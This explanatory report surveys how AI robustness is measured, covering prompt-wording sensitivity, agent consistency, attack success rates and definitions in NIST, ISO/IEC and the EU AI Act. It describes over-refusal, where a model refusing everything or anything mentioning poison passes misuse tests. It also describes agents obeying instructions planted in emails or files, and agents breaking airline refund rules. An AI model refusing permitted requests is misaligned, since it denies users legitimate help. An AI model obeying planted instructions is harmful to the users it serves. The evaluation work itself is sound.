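The choice of wording can decide which model ranks first. Among the six models with public parameters, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. Rank correlation measures how large the differences are, where 1 means an identical order and one such swap gives 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but padding with quotation marks or new lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, so models often moved several places.

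Model rankings also vary with the wording of the prompt when the answers are free text. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's ideas are, compared six wordings of one open-ended prompt. Rank correlations between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses to each new wording, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

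### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also propose a score for brittleness. For each question and each version of it, they record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then split the variance of these numbers in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

Brittleness is the share of the total variance that falls within questions, where a model answers the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The rest is variance between questions, which is high when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. In the example with five wordings, all three models have a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Brittleness is 0% if the errors always fall on the same questions, about 80% if they are independent, and 89% if they never overlap.

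Brittleness was roughly 50% for most of the models with public parameters and more than 25% for the commercial ones. Because it is a share, it can be high when the total is small. A model that makes one error in 1,000 answers, on a question it otherwise gets right, has a brittleness close to 100%, though few users would call it brittle. This may be why MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were two of the most brittle benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on them and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording.

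Without repeated runs, the score also can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. They therefore describe the variance within questions as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### Is the sensitivity real?

Part of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording can come from how answers are graded. A simple program might look for the phrase "The answer is B" and mark "B, because the others are metals" as wrong. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase its answers differently, its measured accuracy falls even though its answers are as good as before. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared such programs with grading by a language model on six datasets, and found that average accuracy was higher and varied less with the prompt when the language model did the grading.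 The paper concludes that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies was an artefact of rigid grading. Carefully designed programs gave results about as stable as the language model's.

This may explain some of the losses in *Brittlebench*, which asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. It would not easily explain why word-level changes lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and paraphrases by only 0.4, since the required answer format was the same in both cases. A person can still understand a badly formatted answer, but a program that depends on it may stop working. Testers have to decide whether they are measuring the model's knowledge or the usefulness of its output.

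The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions, while in *Brittlebench* most models lost less than one point. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied which of two threatened things a model would deal with first, such as a dog or a painting left out in the rain. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models' choices did not shift by a statistically reliable amount. The paper adds that other rewordings might have an effect.

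The quality of the paraphrases could account for some of these differences. Researchers usually have a language model write them, because people could not write enough. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, used five paraphrases for nearly all of about 54,000 questions. A paraphrase that drops a detail can make a question harder, which the tester might mistake for a lack of robustness. One that replaces an awkward sentence with a standard phrase can make the question easier, and Romanou and colleagues say this may have affected their own results. A language model and human experts checked samples of their altered questions and judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed for an answer.

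### Format and answer order

Accuracy can also depend on how a question is laid out. In HELM, OPT chose the most plausible continuation of a short scene from four options. It got 79.1% right when each option appeared in a separate prompt, but 30.2% when all four appeared together, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Romanou and colleagues cite work in which changing the order of the options lowered accuracy on MMLU.

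Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is a useful test because the tester does not have to judge whether the question's meaning has changed. A model that picks "Paris" when it is option A should still pick it when it is option C. The tester has to compare the content of the answers rather than their letters, because a model that always chooses A would keep the same letter but change its answer.

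### Contrast sets

All these tests reward a model for keeping its answer the same, which it can do by ignoring part of the question. Contrast sets test for this fault by making small changes to the input that alter the right answer. For example, the invented film review "I expected to be bored, but I loved it" could be changed to "I expected to love it, but I was bored." A model that relies on the word "love" will call both reviews positive, though the second is negative.

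If a test pairs each positive review with a negative one and counts a pair as passed only when the model labels both correctly, a model that calls every review positive scores zero, because it gets one review in each pair wrong.

The HELM team used contrast sets for only two tasks, yes-or-no questions and film reviews, because few existed. A program can add typos to any text, but someone has to write each contrasting example and work out its new answer. On the film reviews, one of the most accurate models lost more than 8% in accuracy on the contrast set, although typos had hardly affected most models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), which assembles existing tests into a suite for the EU AI Act, also cites contrast sets as a robustness benchmark.

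### Repeated runs

Users may care as much about how consistently an agent works as about how often it works on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

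They measure outcome consistency by the share p of runs in which the agent completes a task:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure reflects only whether the results are the same. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average over five runs, so a score somewhat above zero may be no better than chance.

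Two related measures combine success with consistency across k runs of a task. Pass@k counts the task as solved if at least one run succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. If an agent has a 60% chance of success in each independent run, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, and pass^k suits an airline whose agent has to get every refund right.

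Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero where possible. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the servers are. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

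Rabanser and colleagues also measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capping the score at 1. They reworded the instructions, renamed or reordered the data that tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data, but their robustness to reworded instructions varied widely. The researchers call this pattern counterintuitive and note that they tested only some of the changes to tools and data that an agent might meet. Because their ratio is an average, it cannot show whether an agent failed the same tasks under each wording.

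Tests of sensitivity to wording require repeated runs of each wording. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task, whatever the wording. If a tester tries five wordings once each, there is a 67% chance that the agent will fail at least once, and the tester may conclude that it is sensitive to wording. Running each wording several times would show that the failures are unrelated to the wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* ran each paraphrase four times.

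### Variation from training

Training the same model twice can produce two different models, because training starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, define robustness as low variation from such causes. They ran 186 experiments, each with 100 different seeds, on image classifiers and on models that forecast quantities such as electricity use.

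One image classifier averaged 91.2% on CIFAR-10 after full training, with a gap of 1.2 points between its best and worst versions. After a twentieth of that training, it averaged 75.9%, with a gap of 11 points. But better average performance did not reliably go with less variation. The two were moderately correlated among forecasting models, at about 0.42, while the relationship among image classifiers was too weak to distinguish from chance. Unusually bad results occurred in 2.8 of every 100 runs for forecasting models, compared with 1.0 for image classifiers.

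These results compare separately trained models, whereas a user who repeats a prompt is using one trained model. They also do not cover language models, because training a leading one 100 times would cost too much for anyone. But they suggest caution about small differences between language models. If one training method beats another by half a point and each has produced only one model, other seeds might have reversed the order.

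### Attack success rate

In misuse tests, evaluators ask a language model for help with something harmful, such as fraud, and the model performs well if it refuses. Agents face a further risk because they read emails, web pages and files written by other people, who can plant instructions for the agent to follow. Researchers call this prompt injection. An agent performs well if it completes the user's task and ignores the planted instructions.

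Both kinds of test usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the system does what the attacker wants. A lower rate is better, and as with image classifiers, it depends on the threat model. Neither the HELM team nor Rabanser and colleagues included attacks in their tests. The HELM team explained that finding the worst input takes many queries adapted to each model, which was not feasible for 30 models. They considered tests by people who try to provoke bad behaviour relevant but hard to do at scale.

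The number of attempts can change the result completely. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. A developer who reports 2% and a critic who reports 87% could be describing the same system. But the calculation assumes that every task is equally vulnerable. The table shows three systems that would all score 2% in a test with one attempt per task.

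| Where the 2% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% chance of failure at each attempt | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| A fifth of the tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| One task in 50 fails every time, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

One attack attempt per task cannot distinguish these systems, just as a single average could not distinguish the three models tested with reworded questions. The tester has to repeat the attacks and report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Independent attempts may still understate the danger, since a real attacker can learn from each failure.

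A system with a score of zero may still be unsafe. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. As with robust accuracy, a stronger attack may also succeed where these failed.

### What the grader counts as success

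Graders can disagree about whether an attack worked. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 70, gives vague or wrong answers to 20, and gives useful help with 10. The attack success rate is 30% if the grader counts every answer that is not a refusal, and 10% if it counts only useful help. The first figure is a better measure of whether the model follows a policy of refusing, while the second better reflects the harm it could do.

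A grader's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts per task increases. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, it adds about one percentage point to the measured success rate when each task gets one attempt. With 100 attempts per task, it would count at least one success on about 63% of tasks even if no attack had worked, assuming its mistakes were independent. When the success rate is high after many attempts, someone should therefore read the supposed successes.

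A program can often check what an agent did, such as whether a payment went through. In tests that plant an attacker's instructions, the program should check whether the agent completed the user's task as well as whether it carried out the attacker's.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the user's task and ignores the planted instruction | 60 | 30 |
| Does neither | 25 | 68 |
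| Completes the user's task and obeys the planted instruction | 5 | 1 |
| Only obeys the planted instruction | 10 | 1 |

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it does little, and one that did nothing would have a perfect rate of 0%. For example, agent A might have a rate of 15% and agent B a rate of 2%, but B might complete only half as many tasks safely. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request would pass a misuse test containing only harmful requests, so these tests need harmless requests too. The harmless requests work best if they closely resemble the harmful ones, as in a contrast set. A model that refuses anything mentioning poison will then fail on a question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs.

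### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody attacks them. Rabanser and colleagues observe that tests of AI safety, such as the agent benchmark AgentHarm, have mostly concerned compliance with harmful requests. They studied the harm agents do while attempting legitimate tasks. In τ-bench, a language model checked each agent's actions against four rules: make no unauthorized changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify customers' identities, and resist customers who try to get around the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

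Their safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a serious violation, such as exposing customers' personal data, in 1% of tasks. Most airlines would strongly prefer the first agent, so they would need to see the frequency and severity of violations separately.

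### Why the scores do not combine

These results measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged into one figure for robustness. A system can get a perfect score on one test and still be useless or dangerous.

| Test | What counts as good performance | A bad system that gets a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy after rewording | As many right answers as before | One that gives the same answer to everything |
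| Contrast sets | The right answer to both versions | One that does well on these pairs but obeys planted instructions |
| Repeated runs | The same result each time | One that always fails |
| Misuse requests | A refusal | One that refuses everything |
| Planted instructions | The user's task done, the attacker's not | On attack success rate alone, one that does nothing |

The tester's choices could also change the average more than any real difference between systems. Suppose an agent scores 95% on reworded instructions and 90% on consistency, and each attempted attack has a 2% chance of success. With one attempt per task, the agent resists attack on 98% of tasks, and the three scores average 94%. With 100 independent attempts per task, the same agent resists attack on only 13% of tasks, and the average falls to 66%.

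An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An agent that scores 95% on rewording, 90% on consistency and 60% on resisting attacks has the same average as one that scores 80%, 75% and 90%. The first may be better for summarizing a company's internally written documents, and the second for answering emails from strangers. Consistency is not always desirable, either. It is bad in a model that complies with harmful requests, and a writer asking for ideas may prefer different answers each time.

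Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). They admit that the weights are a matter of judgment and advise users to look at the separate measures that matter for their purpose. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. They suggest that an organization could set separate minimum levels for consistency and safety before it uses an agent outside a trial.

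## Robustness in the NIST framework and ISO standards

Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum levels for robustness, but NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not set any. It defines robustness broadly and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. ISO, which publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), does not set levels either, but a recent ISO/IEC draft would require developers to set their own before testing.

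### The wording of NIST's definition

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third section of the framework. It discusses robustness under one of them, "valid and reliable", rather than listing it separately. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use.

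NIST takes its definition of "robustness or generalizability" from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. Under this definition, a robust system can keep performing at the same level in "a variety of circumstances". NIST apparently added the words "or generalizability", since they are outside the text it quotes.

NIST follows the definition with a more demanding explanation. It says a robust system should function appropriately in a broad set of conditions, including "uses of AI systems not initially anticipated", and should "minimize potential harms to people if it is operating in an unexpected setting".

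These demands can conflict with the definition. For example, a hospital might use an X-ray classifier on children although the developer trained it only on adults. If the classifier is as accurate as before, it satisfies the definition. If it would have been less accurate, but it detects that the images are unfamiliar and passes them to a radiologist, it limits the harm without maintaining its performance. NIST gives no rule for deciding whether the classifier is robust in the second case.

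NIST also writes that the system should "perform exactly as it does under expected uses". Taken literally, this allows no change in performance, and no test could confirm it. If a classifier is about 90% accurate on 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so a tester could not distinguish identical performance from a small drop. NIST probably did not mean "exactly" so strictly.

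Robustness in unanticipated uses is also hard to test, because a tester has to anticipate a use to write a test for it. Testers can still check general safeguards, for example by giving the system inputs it was not built for and checking whether it detects them. Like a score on the strange distortions in LAION-C, the results are indirect evidence of how the system would perform in uses nobody anticipated.

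Equating robustness with generalizability could also mislead developers, since anyone who took "generalizability" in its standard sense could offer an ordinary test score as evidence of robustness. NIST evidently means something broader, because it describes external validity as being "generalizable beyond the training conditions". But it asks for external validity in its paragraph on accuracy, so a test on images from a new hospital could count as evidence of either accuracy or robustness.

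NIST recommends that accuracy measurements come with details of the test method and with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. It makes no equivalent recommendation for robustness, possibly because a test set for expected use cannot represent unexpected settings. NIST could still have asked developers to document the changes in conditions they tested.

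### Attacks and resilience

NIST deals with deliberate attacks mainly under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient", where it lists adversarial examples, data poisoning (tampering with training data) and the theft of models or data as common security concerns. Researchers would say a car's camera system lacks robustness if it misreads a road sign because of fog or because someone has put a sticker on the sign. In NIST's framework, the fog failure belongs under "valid and reliable" and the sticker failure under "secure and resilient".

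There are good reasons to separate robustness from security, since attacks call for a threat model and a worst-case test, while average performance may be enough for fog. But NIST's definition of robustness does not exclude attacks, because an attack is one of the circumstances a system may face. A company that follows the framework could therefore report results on adversarial examples under robustness or security, or leave them out of its robustness report because it considers them its security team's responsibility.

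NIST also covers graceful degradation under "secure and resilient". It describes a resilient system as one that withstands unexpected events or changes, or keeps its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully when this is necessary". It then describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after such an event. A server that crashes and restarts within a minute is resilient in the second sense, but it did not withstand the event. NIST says only that resilience "relates to robustness", and the two are hard to tell apart because NIST also calls for robust systems to limit harm in unexpected settings.

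The framework does not describe attacks in detail. NIST published a fuller account in March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and sets out ways to mitigate them. The taxonomy covers both predictive and generative AI, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*. These categories are more useful to a tester than "a variety of circumstances" because they can define a threat model, such as an attacker who knows a classifier's parameters and can alter its inputs, but not its training data. The taxonomy provides a common language for describing such threats, but an organization still has to decide what rate of successful attacks it would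 accept.

NIST is already replacing this edition. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft by Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues (2026), also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and it includes a new index of such attacks. The draft refers to "SI systems", short for super intelligence, but the term isn't limited to systems more capable than people. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

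### Failing gracefully and foreseeable use

An older US definition requires a robust system to work correctly and reliably in a "wide range" of operating conditions, and to "fail gracefully" when conditions fall outside that range. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for sensitive government systems, included this definition in the 2015 edition of its glossary, CNSSI 4009, and NIST reproduces it in its online computer security glossary.

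This definition was written for information security in general, but it solves a problem in the newer definition. It separates conditions inside a stated range from those outside it and sets a different requirement for each. The X-ray classifier that refers children's images to a radiologist would be robust if its stated range covered only adults, but not if the hospital had included children. A tester therefore cannot reach a verdict until someone has stated the range. The definition requires only that the range be "wide", so a developer might be tempted to leave out difficult conditions.

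The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, takes a similar view in its AI Principles of 2019, revised in 2024. Under its principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their life cycle and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks, whether in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Under the 2024 revision, there should also be ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves badly. Wang and colleagues cite a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology, as containing a requirement very similar to the OECD principle.

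The OECD's term "foreseeable" is easier to apply than NIST's "not initially anticipated", because a team can list foreseeable misuses and test them. But the OECD also includes "other adverse conditions", which removes much of this advantage by making the list endless. The OECD calls for appropriate functioning, whereas NIST's definition requires a constant level of performance. A system that shuts down safely in a flood might be functioning appropriately even though it performs no task.

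### "Any" circumstances

ISO/IEC has a separate series on testing, ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. In part 1, a technical report, ISO/IEC (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". According to a note, the report mainly concerns changes in input data, but the definition is broad to avoid excluding hardware failure and other circumstances.

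The change from "a variety of" to "any" greatly affects testing. If robustness means maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, a tester can try several conditions and stop, and a failure under some other condition does not refute the claim. If it means maintaining performance under any circumstances, a single failure refutes the claim, and no finite number of successes proves it. Suppose a system passes in 300 conditions drawn at random from all those it could meet. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still fail in 1% of all possible conditions.

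No system can meet this definition if "any circumstances" is taken literally. A speech recognizer, for example, cannot maintain its performance with the microphone unplugged. The draft of part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) keeps the word "any" but describes robustness as a general goal that involves several properties. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, and out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside it. The draft's example is a speech recognizer for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech, a poor microphone or a corrupted audio file would test its in-domain robustness, while Austrian German would test its out-of-domain robustness.

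Suppose a speech recognizer gets 94% of words right in ordinary recordings, 92% with background speech, 93% with a poor microphone, 60% when the file is corrupted, and 84% with Austrian speakers. If a drop of up to three percentage points is acceptable, whether the recognizer counts as robust depends on how the definition of robustness is worded.

| Wording | What the tester has to show | Verdict |
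|---|---|---|
| "A variety of circumstances" | Performance holds in several conditions | Robust, if the tester relies on background speech and the poor microphone |
| "Any circumstances", taken literally | Performance holds in every possible condition | Not robust |
| "Any circumstances" within the intended domain | Performance holds in every condition that belongs to the domain | Not robust, because of the corrupted files |
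| CNSSI 4009 | Performance holds within a stated range, and the system fails gracefully outside it | Robust, if the range leaves out corrupted files and Austrian German and the recognizer warns the user about both |

The third wording seems the most useful of the four for a performance test because it is strict but has a limit. It still depends on how well someone has described the domain. According to the draft, describing a domain is often difficult, and much harder for some domains than others.

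### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the series gives background and contains no requirements. ISO/IEC describes a typical assessment in six steps. The evaluators state the robustness goal and the metrics they will use to judge whether the system meets it. They write a test protocol, run the tests, analyse the outcomes, interpret them, and decide whether the system has met the goal. If it has not, they return to an earlier step, where they may plan new tests or change the metrics. Allowing changes to the metrics is a weakness because a developer could keep changing them until the system passed. Readers would therefore need to see the failed attempts too.

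The report sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on data sets, formal methods prove mathematical properties, and empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgment. According to ISO/IEC, each type in practice gives only a partial indication of robustness.

ISO/IEC also explains why a vague robustness goal is useless. The goal "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is not well defined, because a network may perform well on unfamiliar inputs from its own domain and fail completely on inputs from another. The report's improved version limits the inputs to the same domain, allows both realistic and hypothetical ones, and refers to a list of metrics. This is still not enough to decide whether a system passes, because it sets no threshold and the metrics can give conflicting results.

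Suppose a network predicts a town's daily electricity demand under unusual weather and may be wrong by up to 5 megawatts. On 99 days out of 100 its error is 1 megawatt, and on the other day it is 30. One metric on the list is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error:

√((99 × 1² + 30²) / 100) = 3.2 megawatts

The network passes on this metric. On another metric from the list, the maximum error, it fails by a wide margin.

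Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full international standard, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which include proofs of robustness for image classifiers. A proof first requires a precise statement of how the system should respond to a change. According to the draft of part 3, formal methods can demonstrate robustness under small variations around given conditions, while statistical methods can cover a wider range but without guarantees.

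Part 3 covers statistical methods. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft for comment on 2 February 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the voting on 28 April. ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as under development after the vote, so the requirements may change before publication.

### Thresholds in the draft of part 3

The draft would require an organization to document the system's intended domain, the changes it should withstand, and the reasons for its choice of data. For most methods, the organization would also have to set a threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the use case and existing good practice. ISO/IEC describes several ways to measure robustness but allows only some of them to be used to judge a single system.

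| Method | What the evaluators measure | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between scores in expected and changed conditions | The system passes if the drop is below the threshold |
| Direct test of a response | The share of test items on which the system responds wrongly to a change, such as a typo | The system passes if the share is below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The estimated probability that the system violates a robustness property | The system passes if the probability is below a critical level |
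| Separability or curvature | The smallest change that alters an answer, or the geometry of the network's outputs | Comparing models only |

The last row matters because research papers usually use robustness scores to compare methods, and ISO/IEC warns against treating these scores as an absolute assessment of one model.

Setting a threshold in advance stops a developer from declaring a robustness result good enough after seeing it. The draft still leaves some room for this, because it lets a developer who set no threshold at the start define one during development, after evaluating the model's baseline performance. By then the developer may know roughly what the model can achieve.

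The rule for performance drops also compares the measured drop with the threshold without mentioning the margin of error. Suppose the threshold is two points, and accuracy falls from 90% on one set of 1,000 images to 88.2% on another. The measured drop of 1.8 points passes, but its margin of error is nearly three points, so the real drop could be more than four. Part 1 was better because it called for an appropriate statistical test before a decision. Under either document, a developer also needs a minimum level of performance, which a test of performance drops does not provide.

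A system's overall score can drop even if it handles every input as well as before. The draft gives the example of a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male. If the system gets 85% of men's words right and 95% of women's, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, though its accuracy for each group is unchanged. ISO/IEC counts this as a robustness concern. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figure might blame noisy recordings instead of the mix of speakers.

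The draft's guidance on attacks is weaker. Unlike NIST, ISO/IEC places adversarial robustness within in-domain robustness. The short clause on measurement calls for the rate of misclassification under a fixed maximum change to the input, and suggests either the multi-step PGD or the single-step fast gradient sign method. It sets no minimum attack strength and does not call for attacks adapted to the defence. A developer could therefore follow the clause and still repeat the mistakes that Croce and Hein identified.

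The draft also suggests that low entropy, which means that a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, can indicate greater robustness. This is doubtful, because Croce and Hein showed that such extreme confidence can also keep ordinary attacks from finding a model's weakness.

Its best feature may be that testing continues after release. A developer who moves a network to hardware that rounds numbers differently should check that the network still meets the thresholds. The organization must regularly collect data from actual use and test the network against the same thresholds, more often if the application is risky. If the network keeps learning, the organization must test each update on both the old and the new data, which would show whether adapting to new conditions had made the network worse under the old ones.

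### Robustness as a part of reliability

ISO/IEC 25059:2023 is a quality model, a structured list of the properties that make an AI system good. It places robustness under reliability, together with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Wang and colleagues report that the 2022 draft defined robustness as the "degree to which" a system can maintain its performance under any circumstances, whereas other ISO/IEC documents use "ability". They read the change as a move towards measurement, since a degree can be high or low. An evaluator could report how robust a system is without having to show that it never fails.

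Treating robustness as part of reliability is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of reliability, which is performance under given conditions for a given time. If robustness covers any circumstances, one part of reliability would be a stricter requirement than reliability itself. The problem disappears if "any circumstances" means any specified conditions, or if robustness is the wider property. Wang and colleagues attribute the second view to ISO/IEC 22989 and to ISO/IEC TR 24028, an earlier report on trustworthiness. NIST avoids the question by discussing the two properties side by side.

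This difference affects what a buyer can infer when a supplier claims that a system is reliable. The supplier should also have evidence of robustness under the ISO/IEC 25059 model, but evidence from the expected conditions would be enough under NIST's definition. A buyer who needs both reliability and robustness should ask for both and name the conditions.

### The case for and against broad definitions

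A broad definition suits NIST's framework, which NIST intends to be voluntary and to apply to any sector or use. A two-point drop in accuracy could be serious in a medical classifier but trivial in a program that recommends songs, so people who know a sector are better placed to decide how large a drop is acceptable. NIST has begun to support this with a profile for critical infrastructure, which is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. It released a concept note for the profile on 7 April 2026.

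Broad definitions also last longer. NIST published its framework in January 2023, before agents that browse the web and make payments were in common use, and its definition of robustness still applies to them. A definition that listed the corruptions in ImageNet-C would not have covered instructions planted in an email. A fixed list also gives developers an incentive to train for the items on it.

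However, nobody can determine whether a system is robust from a definition that names no changes, metric or threshold. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, NIST specifies the target only as "performance" and leaves the modifier, domain and tolerance open. One company could test a model on blurred images, another could test the same model on reworded captions, and they could reach opposite conclusions while both citing NIST's definition correctly. Because the framework is voluntary, nobody has to choose between those conclusions. The developer is also the first to set the levels, and has an interest in a favorable result.

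These objections apply more strongly to using a broad definition alone than to having one. A vocabulary does not need thresholds if another document requires someone to set them, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 would for neural networks. NIST's framework has no such requirement. NIST is revising the framework and could reduce the problem by asking for the same documentation of robustness tests that it already asks for with accuracy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but the definition of robustness mentions none of these.

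## Robustness in the EU AI Act and attempts to test for it

NIST's framework is voluntary, but the European Union is making robustness a legal requirement. The idea goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and technically robust, and one of its principles was "technical robustness and safety". It wrote that technically robust systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm".

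The guidelines counted resilience to attack as part of technical robustness. The Commission did much the same in a 2020 white paper, but its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, moved attacks to a separate heading, cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) trace this change in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and point out that Recital 27 of the final Act still reflects the older meaning. The recital, which refers to the guidelines, includes resilience to attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness", while the binding articles treat such attempts as a matter of cybersecurity. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not strictly binding, although the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight.

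### What Article 15 requires

The Act requires robustness only of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery or toys. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make sure the system complies with Article 15.

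| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 15(1) | Systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle |
| 15(2) | The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods |
| 15(3) | Providers must declare levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use |
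| 15(4) | Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning must deal with feedback loops |
| 15(5) | Systems must be resilient to outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities |

These paragraph numbers are from the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Some papers use the numbering of earlier drafts. Guldimann et al. and Tamponi et al., for instance, cite the requirement of resilience to errors as Article 15(3).

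Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are less technical than these. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements and removed those that put no obligation on a provider or user, which left 87 requirements. Four raters classified only a minority of these as directly addressing a source of risk specific to AI. Most obliged providers to set up a process or produce a document.

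Article 15(4) covers errors within the system and in its surroundings, particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. It lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy works well against independent failures. If two servers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But a second copy of an image classifier gives no protection against fog, because both copies will misread the same foggy image. A better option in such cases, suggested in the 2019 guidelines, is to switch from the statistical model to fixed rules or to a person, though this helps only if the system can detect that something is wrong.

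A feedback loop arises when a system's output affects its later input. For example, a lender's model learns who repays loans only from the applicants it approved. If it wrongly rejects people from one district, it will collect no data that could correct the mistake. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs from such loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. A model that stays fixed after release can also be caught in a feedback loop. If a navigation app recommends a quiet road, the road will fill with traffic, but the app's fixed model will keep predicting that it is empty. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(1) may still require providers to address loops in fixed models, because the loops can make a system less accurate.

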